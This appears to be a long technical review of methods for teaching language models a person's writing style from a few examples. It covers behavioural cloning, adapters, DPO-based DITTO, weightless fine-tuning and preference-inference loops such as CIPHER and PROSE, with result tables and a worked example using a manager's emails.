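To give behavioural cloning a fair start, the researchers first trained an agent on 1,000 trajectories, or about 12,000 moves, from users with other preferences. For each new user, they fine-tuned a copy of this agent on the user's examples, holding out one example and using the loss on it to decide when to stop early. In PREDICT, GPT-4o instead read descriptions of the user's trajectories and inferred a list of likes and dislikes, which a standard path-finding algorithm then used to collect objects.

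The table shows the average returns for ten users over five repetitions of the experiment. The oracle has the true list. The last column gives each return on the normalised scale.

| Agent | Return | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | −0.07 | 0% |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.01 | 2.8% |
| Simplified PREDICT | 1.22 | 60.6% |
| PREDICT | 1.40 | 69.0% |
| Oracle | 2.06 | 100% |

The distance between the ends of the scale is 2.06 + 0.07 = 2.13. Behavioural cloning covers 0.06 of it and PREDICT covers 1.47, so the gap is

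1.47 / 2.13 − 0.06 / 2.13 = 69.0% − 2.8% = 66.2 percentage points

This is the "66.2%" improvement over behavioural cloning in the paper's abstract. Most of it doesn't depend on PREDICT's refinements, because the simplified version, which makes one inference and never checks it, already beats behavioural cloning by 57.7 points.

Behavioural cloning learned almost nothing about the users. Its return varied by 0.10 between repetitions, which is more than its lead over the agent with no preferences. But a return near zero doesn't show what went wrong, because an agent scores about zero if it picks up nothing, and also if it picks up objects at random, since liked and disliked attributes cancel out.

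The agent had very little to learn from. Each user supplied five examples in sequence, and the agent attempted each task using only the earlier ones. By the fifth task it had seen four. One was reserved for early stopping, which left three for training, or about 36 moves. The pre-training can't have helped with the preferences. If some users like each colour and others dislike it, an agent trained on all of them learns to ignore colour. It then has to learn from those 36 moves both that colour matters and which colour this user likes.

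PREDICT had a much easier task. Its instructions fixed the form of a preference, so GPT-4o only had to fill in likes and dislikes of particular shapes and colours, and the path-finding algorithm handled the walking. Even so, the overlap between PREDICT's lists and the true lists, measured as the number of items in both divided by the number in either, averaged only 0.49. For two lists of four items, that means between two and three correct. The experiment shows that a learner with the right vocabulary and a competent planner can benefit a lot from examples that are far too few to train a network. It doesn't separate the benefit of written preferences from the benefit of the planner.

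The 66.2-point result comes from a task with coloured shapes, so it also does not show how well behavioural cloning, or fine-tuning on a person's texts, would work for writing. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues did not run this baseline on the writing tasks in PLUME, where they compared their method with CIPHER and with examples in the prompt.

Fine-tuning is likely to work better for text. A language model has already read many terse emails and many polite ones, so training only needs to shift probability towards a kind of writing it can already produce. An 80-token email also contains several times as many decisions as a 12-move walk. In the DITTO experiments, fine-tuning Mistral 7B on seven texts by an author was better on average than putting the same texts in its prompt, although fine-tuning's win rate ranged from 18% for one student to 86% for another.

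### One adapter per person

A company with many users needs to keep their styles separate. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with OPPU, a system that trains a small adapter on each person's history and loads it when that person makes a request. All users share the same base model.

An adapter for one manager takes up only about 13 megabytes. That assumes rank 8 and three 4,096-by-4,096 matrices adapted in each of 32 layers, which gives 6.3 million numbers. A million users would need about 13 terabytes of storage and a million training runs, plus further runs whenever somebody adds new texts.

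Separate adapters don't solve the problem that the loss treats facts and habits alike. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, try to stop the adapter from learning the facts. Their method works on activations, the lists of numbers that pass between the layers of a network as it reads, and has five steps:

1. Have a language model rewrite each training text as plain statements that keep the people, events and claims but drop the author's style.
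2. Train a LoRA adapter on these statements alone. It learns what the author writes about.
3. Find the k directions in the activations that this adapter responds to most, using singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into its most important parts. Discard the adapter.
4. Remove those directions from the activations that enter the adapted parts of the network.
5. Train a new adapter on the original texts with the directions removed, and keep them removed when the model writes.

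If the columns of a matrix V are the k directions, each at right angles to the others and of length one, the fourth step replaces an activation x with

x − VVᵀx

If activations have two dimensions and the only content direction is (1, 0), removing that direction turns the activation (3, 4) into (0, 4). The new adapter then can't learn from what the 3 encoded, at least at that point in the network. Wang and colleagues remove only a few directions from a few parts of the model, so the rest can still handle content.

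They tested the method on 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books. The model had to write a passage in an author's style from a short description of its content. The style score measures the extent to which six authorship classifiers attributed the passages to the right author. The content score measures how well the passages followed the description, as judged by two models. The copying score measures how many of the passages' short word sequences also appear in the author's training texts. All three scores range from 0 to 100, and lower is better for copying.

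| Method | Style | Content | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (StyleTunedLM) | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning brought the style much closer than prompting did, but it copied heavily and often strayed from the requested content. EDITORS did better on all three measures. Four of the six classifiers were themselves trained with EDITORS, which could have favoured it, but the other two ranked the methods in the same order.

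Ordinary training picks up content quickly. In a further test, Wang and colleagues trained the final adapter for a few steps on the original texts before training it with the content directions removed. The style score hardly changed, going from 55.1 to 54.1, but the content score fell from 68.2 to 39.2 and copying rose from 27.4 to 45.6. Stopping early is therefore not a reliable protection against copying, because a few steps of ordinary training were enough to increase it and the later training didn't undo the increase.

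These authors had each published at least five books, so the results don't carry over directly to five emails. Plain statements drawn from five emails would yield only a handful of names and requests, and an adapter trained on them might learn directions that have more to do with email in general than with this manager's subjects. The idea behind the method, giving the model the facts separately so that it is less likely to learn them from the texts, is easier to transfer than the method itself. Writing fuller situations into the training prompts does some of this without extra training.

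### Changing the output instead of the weights

Fine-tuning matters to the manager only because it changes the probabilities of the next token. Zhang and colleagues try to compute that change directly, without changing the weights. Their method works on logits, the scores a model gives to every token before converting them into probabilities. Raising a token's logit makes the token more probable.

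The method first measures how wrong the model's predictions are on the person's texts. At each position s, it subtracts the predicted probabilities from the correct answer, which is 1 for the token the person used and 0 for all others. If the model gave "Need" 2% and "I" 50%, and the manager wrote "Need", the result is +0.98 for "Need" and −0.50 for "I". This list of differences is the residual, r_s. Adding a small multiple of it to the logits would make the prediction at that position more accurate.

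A new email has different positions, so the method has to estimate how far each correction applies there. In fine-tuning, the weights provide the link, because changing them to fix one prediction alters others too. Zhang and colleagues estimate the link with dropout, which means switching off random parts of the network. They run the model ten times on the manager's old text and ten times on the new draft, switching off the same parts in each matching pair of runs. If the logits at the two positions rise and fall together, they probably depend on the same weights, and a correction at one should carry over to the other. The change to the logits at position t of the new draft is

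Δz_t = η × Σ_s M_{t←s} r_s, where M_{t←s} = C_ts (C_ss + λI)^−1

C_ts records how the logits at the two positions vary together across the runs, and C_ss records how the logits at the old position vary with one another. The constant η sets the step size, and λ keeps the calculation stable. The method repeats the step 400 times to imitate longer training, and the residuals shrink as the predictions improve.

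Zhang and colleagues prove that this approximates one step of fine-tuning if the logits respond linearly to small changes in the weights and dropout disturbs all the weights equally. Neither condition holds exactly in a real network. Ten runs can also reveal at most nine independent patterns of variation among about 150,000 tokens. For one author and one prompt, the researchers compared one step of their method with one step of fine-tuning. Over the ten tokens that their method raised most, the two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.875, where 1 means the same direction. Over the top 50, the similarity was 0.601.

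Weightless Fine-Tuning produced output about as good as ordinary fine-tuning did. On three tasks (paper titles, news headlines and paraphrased tweets), the average word overlap with the person's real text was 33.5 for Weightless Fine-Tuning with Qwen3-8B, 32.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and 27.1 for five examples in the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 28.7, 25.9 and 19.8. Two annotators compared 50 pairs of outputs for style and preferred Weightless Fine-Tuning to ordinary fine-tuning in 31 of them on average. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 12% of the time.

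The comparison with prompting is uneven because fine-tuning used up to 50 texts per author and the prompts used five. Zhang and colleagues also tried prompts with up to 20 examples, but five worked best. Their method, however, needs more than a handful of texts to do much better than prompting. With half of each author's texts, its average score with Qwen3-8B fell from 33.5 to 30.9, and with a quarter it fell to 28.8, less than two points above prompting with five examples.

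Weightless Fine-Tuning used less than 7% of the computation that ordinary fine-tuning needed to reach a similar score on paper titles. It saves that computation during preparation, but it has to run the model ten times for every token of a draft, so somebody who writes thousands of emails may be better off fine-tuning once. The method also needs the logits for every token and control over dropout, which a user of a typical commercial chatbot does not have. The manager could use it only with a model that has downloadable weights, and such a model can also be fine-tuned on five emails in a couple of minutes.

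## Turning a few examples into many comparisons

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the manager's five emails, but it uses no examples of what the manager would not write. If the model still opens with "I hope this finds you well", nothing in the training data marks that as a mistake. DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), the method of Shaikh and colleagues, gets these examples by having the model write its own drafts for the five situations. Training then treats every draft as worse than the email the manager sent.

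This also helps with the errors that build up in behavioural cloning. Ross and Bagnell's remedy needed the demonstrator to take part in repeated rounds of training. With DITTO, the model trains on texts it wrote, including their slips, and the manager does nothing after handing over the emails. But the training only makes a slip less likely, and doesn't show the model how the manager would have continued after one.

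### The loss function

DITTO learns from comparisons by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a simpler alternative to RLHF. RLHF looks for the model π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. For any given reward r, the best π is

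π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The next step, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, is to put this into the usual formula for the probability that people prefer one text to another, σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Both texts answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains contains no separate reward model, and the loss for one comparison is

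L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

- x is the situation, such as asking the finance team for the March figures.
- y⁺ is the winning text, usually the manager's email, and y⁻ is the losing text, a draft.
- π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the frozen reference.
- Each logarithm measures how much more probable the text has become since training began. Multiplied by β, it acts as the text's reward.
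- σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that y⁺ wins, and −log makes the loss large when that probability is small.

Before training, π_θ and π_ref are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of an 80-token email by 10 and lowers that of a draft by 10. With β at 0.05, the value Shaikh and colleagues use, the difference in rewards is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. A rise of 10 over 80 tokens makes each token only about 13% more probable on average, so small changes throughout a text are enough to reduce the loss this much.

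The size of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(difference in rewards), which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.27 in this example. Updates from a pair therefore shrink as the model gets better at separating it. The loss depends only on the difference, so it would still be 0.31 if the email's log-probability fell by 10 and the draft's by 30, even though the manager's own email would have become less probable.

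### From five emails to 3,200 comparisons

With the published settings, DITTO would treat the manager's emails as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the five emails, stopping well before it memorises them. Keep a frozen copy as the reference.
2. Have the current model write ten drafts for each of the five situations.
3. Rank the texts for each situation. The manager's email comes first, then the newest drafts, then older drafts, with the oldest last.
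4. Draw a batch of about 24 comparisons from this ranking and update the weights with the DPO loss. Do this ten times.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated model, and finish after 40 updates in all.

The four rounds produce 200 drafts. Each draft is ranked below one of the manager's emails, which gives 200 comparisons. Pairing drafts from different rounds for the same situation gives another 3,000. The drafts show where the model's current writing differs from the manager's, but all the evidence about the manager's preferences still comes from the five emails.

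Each batch mixes three kinds of comparison:

| Winner | Loser | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The person's text | A draft from the current round | 70% |
| The person's text | A draft from an earlier round | 20% |
| A later draft | An earlier draft | 10% |

Comparisons with current drafts target the mistakes the model still makes. Comparisons with earlier drafts, which Shaikh and colleagues call replay, keep it from returning to old mistakes. If these were the only two kinds, training would lower the probability of everything except the five emails, which encourages memorisation. A third kind ranks later drafts above earlier ones, which lowers the probability of the earliest drafts most and affects the model's recent writing less.

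Shaikh and colleagues keep the reference fixed so that the model can't stray too far from where it began. In this they deliberately depart from self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). SPIN also ranks human text above the model's own and uses the same loss, but according to *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), it replaces the reference with the newly trained model at the end of each round. Both logarithms then return to zero and the loss to 0.69, so every round pushes the model as hard as the first, and the penalty covers only the distance moved since the last round. The SPIN experiments used 14,000 to 50,000 examples. With only five, there is much less to stop this repeated pushing from ending in memorisation.

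### When a draft is better than the person's text

The ranking assumes that the person's own way of writing earns the highest expected reward. Even if it does, some drafts will be better than some of the person's own texts. Suppose the quality of the manager's emails and the quality of the drafts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the emails are one standard deviation better on average. A random draft will still be better than a random email 24% of the time. Once training has narrowed the gap to a quarter of a standard deviation, this rises to 43%, so nearly half the comparisons rank the worse text higher.

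Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that individual pairs may break the ranking, but they say that using it works well in practice and that earlier research found comparisons made this way consistent with the preference formula behind DPO. These errors matter most late in training, when the drafts have become good.

Accidents in the examples are a more serious problem because DITTO repeats them. Each email wins 40 comparisons with drafts over the four rounds. If the manager mistyped a word in an email, or was curt because of a bad week, the typo or curt tone is on the winning side all 40 times. And if someone rambles but wants crisp emails, ranking their own emails above the drafts is wrong from the first draft.

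The assumption that later drafts are better than earlier ones isn't guaranteed to hold either. Shaikh and colleagues found that their models tended to improve from round to round, with a slight dip in the second.

One possible safeguard is to discard any draft that the model judges consistent with the person's writing, as Cho and colleagues do in their prompting method, Trial-Error-Explain. This filter would fit between steps 2 and 3 of DITTO, but it would depend on a model's judgement of style, which DITTO otherwise needs only for evaluation.

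Shaikh and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, DITTO can produce writing with a higher expected reward than the demonstrations. Roughly, the trained model must end up closer to the best possible model than to the reference. This result is hard to reconcile with the assumption behind the ranking. If the person's writing is already the best possible on average, a model can surpass only the particular texts they provided, and only if those are below their usual standard.

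### Twenty authors with seven texts each

The main test covered ten students, who wrote emails and essays on controversial topics, and ten journalists. For each author, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small model with downloadable weights, on seven texts and had it write for new tasks. GPT-4 judged the outputs in pairs. Each method's win rate is its average against the other six, so 50% is average among the seven methods and doesn't measure how close the writing came to the author's own.

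| Method | Students | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 with examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral with examples in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| Mistral without examples | 27.3% | 18.1% |

Averaged over the two groups, DITTO's lead is 12 points over fine-tuning, 18 over GPT-4 with examples, 20 over SPIN and 33 over Mistral with examples. Some gaps in the paper's text don't match its table, such as 9.3 points for SPIN and 27 for GPT-4 with examples. The headline figure of 19 points, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* repeats, averages over strong and weak competing methods, so the 12-point lead is the relevant figure for someone who would otherwise fine-tune.

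Much of DITTO's advantage over fine-tuning comes from its consistency. Fine-tuning had win rates of only 18% and 28% for two of the students, while DITTO reached 63% and 69%. These two students account for more than half of DITTO's total gain on student texts. DITTO added little where fine-tuning already worked well, and for one student it scored lower (79% against 86%). DITTO beat every other method for nine of the ten journalists. Among students, it was best or tied for best for only five, and its lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant.

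DITTO did less well in later comparisons. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o compare DITTO's output with the authors' real texts from the same two collections, and DITTO won 25% of the time for students and 10% for journalists. They also compared DITTO with newer models that were just given the examples in their prompts. Claude 3 Sonnet beat DITTO in 74% of comparisons for students and 86.5% for journalists, while GPT-4o beat it in 42.5% for students and 76.5% for journalists.

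These results reflect both the method and the model, since DITTO was still running on Mistral 7B. Shaikh and colleagues did not test other models or sizes, so the results don't show that DITTO would fail to improve a stronger model. But the combined result is the relevant one for a manager choosing between training a small model and prompting a large one.

### Sixteen people with four emails each

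Because GPT-4 may favour text that reads like a language model's, Shaikh and colleagues also ran a study with people. They recruited 16 through Twitter, many of them doctoral students who knew how to prompt a language model. Each person named four email tasks and wrote four demonstrations, two for each of two tasks. The other two tasks were for testing. Participants then made 20 blind choices between outputs from five methods, one of which used a prompt they had written and refined themselves.

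| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with examples in the prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with the participant's own prompt | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 27.3% |

Each method appeared in 128 of the 320 choices, and DITTO won 88 of its 128. Its lead over every other method was statistically significant. The participants' own prompts did slightly worse than their examples, even though the participants had practice in prompting. This fits the earlier evidence that people struggle to put their preferences into words.

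An earlier version of *Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reported higher figures, 72.1% for DITTO and 60.1% for fine-tuning. The introduction to the final version still gives gaps that match these old results.

The demonstrations included some text written by GPT-4, because each task came with a GPT-4 draft that participants could edit or ignore. On average, their edits changed slightly less than half of the draft. The text they kept may have anchored them, as in the hot dog example, and DITTO treated all of it as preferred.

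One participant replaced a polite draft about the film *Inception* with an email headed "WTF even happens in Tenet?" DITTO's email about a new recipe was similarly chatty, with asides such as "(lentil bolognesa?)", but it still began with "Hope you're doing well", which the participant had not written. GPT-4, given the same examples in its prompt, overdid the style and called its recipe "bomb-diggity". Across the study, the words that distinguished GPT-4's emails from DITTO's included "greatly", "appreciate" and "understanding", which are common in formal thank-yous.

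### Which parts of the method matter

Shaikh and colleagues removed one part of DITTO at a time and repeated the test on the students' texts.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No ranking of later drafts above earlier ones | 68.1% |
| No replay of earlier drafts | 63.6% |
| All drafts written at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference updated during training | 45.8% |

Writing all the drafts at the start lowers performance by nearly 13 points. Those drafts contain only the mistakes the model made before this stage of training, and it soon stops making them. Updating the reference model lowers performance by 24 points, and Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting. SPIN also updates its reference model, which may explain much of its poor performance with seven texts. Ranking the drafts against one another, the most elaborate part of the theory, adds only two points.

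Generating ten drafts per situation instead of two also raised the win rate by about 21% in relative terms and made results more even across authors. More than ten brought no further gain, and too many rounds made the writing worse. The starting model must also already be able to follow instructions. When Shaikh and colleagues started from a version of Mistral that hadn't been trained to do so, fine-tuning won only 10.4% of comparisons with DITTO, and examples in the prompt won 9.4%.

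Three examples bring most of the benefit of seven. Compared with a single example, performance was 5% better with two, 11.9% better with three and 15.4% better with seven. The manager could therefore try DITTO with three emails before looking for more.

It also seems to help if the examples are cohesive. A language model rated the cohesion of each author's texts, and the ratings correlated at 0.42 with DITTO's gain over putting the examples in the prompt. If the correlation covers all 20 authors, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 7% of the time. This gives some support to keeping a separate set of examples for each audience, but not to limiting a set to a single topic, such as five emails about the same budget.

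### Examples against preference pairs

The manager could also supply comparisons directly by reading pairs of drafts and choosing the better one. To see how many choices would match a few examples, one of the DITTO paper's authors wrote four emails and judged 500 pairs of drafts by Mistral 7B. Training the model on the 500 choices with DPO worked less well than using DITTO with the four emails. Even when the drafts came from a version of Mistral already fine-tuned on those emails, matching DITTO took more than 500 choices.

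The likely reason is that neither draft in a pair resembles what the person wants. One of the four emails announced an outing for "EYE SCREAM", and another signed off with "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone". Choosing between two polite announcements can't convey a taste for this, because neither contains anything like it. A demonstration gives the learner an example of it.

This test used 20 pairs of outputs for each setting and involved one person, who had helped design the method and whose style is far from any model's default. Someone who only wants shorter emails could show that preference in far fewer choices, since some drafts are always shorter than others.

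### Time and lost skills

Training on seven texts took 15 minutes with DITTO and two with fine-tuning, on a single data-centre GPU. Most of the extra time goes into generating drafts. The difference hardly matters for one manager, but for a company with a million users, DITTO would take about 250,000 GPU-hours instead of 33,000.

DITTO also damages skills unrelated to email. Shaikh and colleagues found that one student's model solved 13% of standard programming problems at the first attempt, down from 31%. Switching off the LoRA adapter avoids this. To decide when to switch it off, they showed the general model the person's texts and the new request, and asked whether the specialised or the general model should handle it. This step returned the score to 31%.

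However, a programming problem is easy to tell from an email. The test didn't include the harder cases, which are requests for a different kind of writing, such as when someone whose examples are all chatty emails asks for a formal report.

### Choosing which drafts should lose

DITTO uses whatever drafts the model writes, while several later methods choose the losing text more deliberately. One baseline in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) pairs each of a person's texts with a version in a neutral style. CoPe, from Bu, Jung and colleagues' *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025), first fine-tunes an adapter on the person's history. It then samples three generic drafts for each task, picks the one that fine-tuning has made least probable relative to the generic model, and trains with DPO to prefer the person's text over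 that draft.

CoPe also uses comparisons while it writes. For each possible next token, it divides the probability under the personal model by the probability under the generic one, then picks the token with the highest ratio. Suppose that for the first word of an email, the personal model still gives "I" a higher probability (40%) than "Need" (30%), while the generic model gives them 50% and 2%. The ratios are 0.8 and 15, so CoPe writes "Need". To avoid odd choices, it considers only tokens whose probability under the personal model is at least a set fraction of the highest. If that fraction is a tenth, the cut-off here is 4%.

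Across five tasks, CoPe's ROUGE-L score, which measures word-sequence overlap with the person's real text, was on average 5.7% higher in relative terms than the score for fine-tuning alone. Bu and colleagues tested CoPe on the 100 users with the longest histories, so the result is little evidence of how well it would work with five emails. The second step might still be useful there, because it needs no more training and directly counteracts a generic tone.

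Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, object to choosing the least likely draft. Such pairs are often trivially easy to separate, and a draft's probability doesn't show how well it suits the person. Training can then reduce the DPO loss while the writing gets worse for its user. They work out how much one update on a pair improves the expected quality of the output, and find it roughly proportional to

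(1 − σ(z)) × (ρ⁺q⁺ − ρ⁻q⁻)

Here z is the difference in rewards inside the DPO loss, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the two texts' quality scores from an outside measure. Each ρ is a text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. At the start, both ratios are about 1 and z is about 0, so the best pair is the one with the largest gap in quality. The formula assumes that the updates from the two texts are nearly unrelated and similar in size.

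GAP-DPO selects pairs by this kind of rule and writes new candidates after each pass through the data. It did better than standard versions of DPO on benchmarks of personal writing. The quality score is a problem for the manager, because word overlap with the five emails would reward copied content, and a judge model's ratings may not match the manager's. DITTO needs no score because it assumes that the person's text is always better.

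### When the drafts catch up

Other critics have focused on SPIN, but two of their objections also apply to DITTO. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that the training signal disappears as the drafts improve. If a draft is identical to the person's text, the two rewards are equal whatever the model's weights are, so the loss stays at 0.69 and can't guide training. They also measured a problem caused by using only the difference between rewards. During SPIN training, human-written responses earned higher rewards than the model's own but became less probable, and a model generates text according to probability, not reward.

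Their alternative, T-SPIN, adds a second comparison, in which the current draft should rank above one from the original model. This comparison still provides a training signal when the first no longer does. It resembles the 10% of DITTO's comparisons that rank later drafts above earlier ones. T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so a text's reward depends only on its probability. Trained on a quarter of a 50,000-example set, T-SPIN matched or beat fine-tuning on the full set.

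Wang and colleagues tested mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, not personal style. Dropping the reference looks risky with five emails, because it removes the restraint that DITTO relies on. A less demanding precaution is to track the log-probability of a held-out email during training and stop if it starts to fall.

Later evidence better supports rewriting the drafts as the model improves. *SPACE* (2025), another attempt to stabilise self-play, compared further training on a fixed set of drafts with training on newly written ones. The new drafts brought substantial gains on Mistral 7B, consistent with DITTO's result, though this experiment used 50,000 human responses instead of seven.

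### Learning a separate reward

DPO leaves the reward implicit in the model's weights, so nobody can read what DITTO has learned. In *Show, Don't Tell*, Shaikh and colleagues say it is unclear whether the training changes only a model's style or its values too. The same comparisons can instead train a separate reward model, as in inverse reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) does this with a large collection of demonstrations, treating each as preferred to the current model's output. The resulting reward model was better at judging responses than one derived from SPIN, but it is another large network and no easier to read.

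*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) restricts the reward to a small set of features that a person chooses. A simple classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own samples using only those features, and its score becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. For the manager, the features might be the number of words, whether the request comes first and whether there is a pleasantry. The classifier's weights would then show which features separate the emails from the drafts, and the manager could remove any that do so only by coincidence. With only five emails, several features may separate them from the drafts perfectly, which leaves the relative weights almost arbitrary. The method also can't discover a habit outside the chosen features.

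## Writing down the preferences that the examples imply

A language model can also read the manager's emails and describe in ordinary sentences what they have in common. This description then replaces the emails in the prompt.

A model will produce a plausible account of almost any text, as the brownie example showed, so its first account may well be wrong. The methods below differ mainly in how they check that account.

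### CIPHER explains the user's corrections

CIPHER, the method of Gao and colleagues, learns from the changes a person makes to a draft. For each new task, it works as follows:

1. Turn the task into an embedding and find the k past tasks most similar to it.
2. Take the descriptions stored with those tasks. If there are several, have the model merge them into one.
3. Write a draft with this description in the prompt, and let the user edit it.
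4. If the user changed almost nothing, store the description that produced the draft. Otherwise, ask the model which preference best explains the edits, and store its answer.

Without the exception in step 4, a model asked to explain an unedited draft would answer that the user has no preferences, even though the draft already met them.

The best versions of CIPHER reduced the simulated user's edits from 48,269 tokens to 32,974 over 200 summaries, and from 31,103 to 8,391 over 200 emails. With the true preference lists, the edits came to 6,573 and 1,851 tokens. CIPHER closed 37% of the gap for summaries and 78% for emails.

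Retrieval seems to account for much of this. When a version inferred a single description from all past edits, whatever the document, its summaries needed 57,915 tokens of edits, more than with no learning at all. No single description suited the simulated user, who wanted encyclopedia articles summarized in bullet points and news summarized as children's stories.

CIPHER also used fewer tokens. Over the 200 emails, a version that retrieved five descriptions used about 209,000, while putting five past edits in the prompt used about 1.2 million. Seven people compared summaries from these two methods, and the majority preferred CIPHER's in 11 of 15 pairs.

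The descriptions were often only partly right. For scientific abstracts, the simulated user wanted an inquisitive tweet in simple English with emojis. In round 111, CIPHER described this as "concise, conversational, whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis", and its description in round 193 was essentially the same. The user had not asked for bullet points in these summaries. They may have remained because of anchoring, like the questions in the hot dog summary.

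The running list of preferences that Gröner and Chiou tested works in a similar way. With simulated users, the drafts improved after the first correction and then stopped improving. With people, the running list was the only one of three conditions in which drafts needed significantly less editing by the tenth summary, but it had just eight participants.

### PREDICT and PROSE write again from each description

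CIPHER infers each description of a person's preferences in one step and stores it without testing it. PREDICT (October 2024) and its successor PROSE (2025) also have the model write a new draft from the revised description and compare that draft with the person's text.

For each new demonstration, PROSE goes through these steps:

1. Retrieve up to three earlier demonstrations of similar tasks, and merge the preferences stored with them into one description.
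2. Write a draft of the new text from this description.
3. Compare the draft with what the person wrote, and revise the description so that it accounts for the differences.
4. Write another draft from the revised description and compare again. Stop when the draft matches the person's text exactly, when the description no longer changes, or after a maximum number of revisions.
5. Split every version of the description into preference components, such as "use emojis".
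6. Have the model score each component against each retrieved demonstration, from −2 if the text strongly contradicts it to +2 if the text strongly confirms it.
7. Drop the components whose average score is below a threshold, and store the rest with the demonstration.

If c is a component and w_1 to w_m are the retrieved demonstrations, the average in step 7 is

v(c) = (1/m) × [score(c, w_1) + … + score(c, w_m)]

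The instructions for step 3 tell the model to write preferences as short commands, such as "use rhetorical questions", and to change the list as little as possible. They also tell it not to soften preferences already on the list.

Splitting the description into separate preferences before scoring it helps keep the correct parts. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give the example of a user who writes as if events could happen and intersperses emojis. If the model scored this as one preference and only the part about emojis was wrong, it might discard the correct part too.

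PREDICT uses at most three revisions per demonstration and a threshold of 0.25. It drops a component only after checking it against at least two demonstrations, so that a single odd verdict can't remove a correct preference. For PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tried several settings and chose up to five revisions for every model. The best threshold was 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model; 0.5 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini; and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-72B.

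### The loop applied to two emails

Suppose the system has already processed the manager's email to the finance team, and has stored one preference with it: "Put the request in the first sentence." The email reads:

> Need the March figures by Friday noon. The board pack goes out at three and the cost section is still empty. Travel and contractor lines matter most, so send those first if the rest isn't ready. A rough spreadsheet is fine; I'll format it here. If anything looks wrong against February, flag it in the file and I'll ring you Friday morning to sort it out.
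>
> R

The manager now supplies a second email, to a colleague called Priya:

> Please move Tuesday's design review to Wednesday at ten. The client has taken our usual slot and won't budge. Before then I need:
>
> 1. the revised floor plan
> 2. the two lighting quotes
> 3. a list of open snags
>
> If any of these is going to be late, tell me today. We can still run the review with two, but not with one.
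>
> R

Before looking at this text, the system writes its own version from the notes for the task and the stored preference:

> Hi Priya,
>
> Could we please move Tuesday's design review to Wednesday at ten? Unfortunately, the client has taken our usual slot. Before then, it would be great if you could send me the revised floor plan, the lighting quotes and a list of open snags. Thank you so much for your flexibility!
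>
> Best regards,
> Robin

The request comes first, but little else matches. The model compares the two emails and revises the description to "Put the request in the first sentence. Leave out greetings and thanks. Number the things you ask for. Sign with one initial." From this it writes a second draft:

> Please move Tuesday's design review to Wednesday at ten. The client has taken our usual slot. Before then, send me:
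>
> 1. the revised floor plan
> 2. the lighting quotes
> 3. a list of open snags
>
> R

This draft is much closer, but it has 33 words and the manager's email has 61. It leaves out the part about delays, so the model adds "Say what to do if something is late" to the description. The third draft includes that too. The model then finds nothing else to change and stops revising.

The system then splits the description into five components and scores each against the email to finance, with a threshold of 0.5:

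| Component | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put the request in the first sentence | +2 | Kept |
| Leave out greetings and thanks | +2 | Kept |
| Sign with one initial | +2 | Kept |
| Say what to do if something is late | +1 | Kept |
| Number the things you ask for | −2 | Dropped |

The email to finance asks for the travel and contractor lines in an ordinary sentence, which contradicts the last component. PREDICT would have kept that component for one more email before dropping it. When the sixth email is due, the system retrieves up to three of the previous five, gathers their components, and has the model combine any that overlap, such as "leave out greetings" and "skip pleasantries".

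The manager may number items whenever there are three or more. If a third email also had a numbered list, the component would average (−2 + 2) / 2 = 0, and PROSE would still drop it. The check can delete a component but can't add the condition that would make it correct. In one published example, PROSE inferred "use rhetorical questions sparingly" for a simulated user whose list of preferences included rhetorical questions. The user's texts used them more than sparingly, so PROSE dropped the whole component instead of just the word "sparingly".

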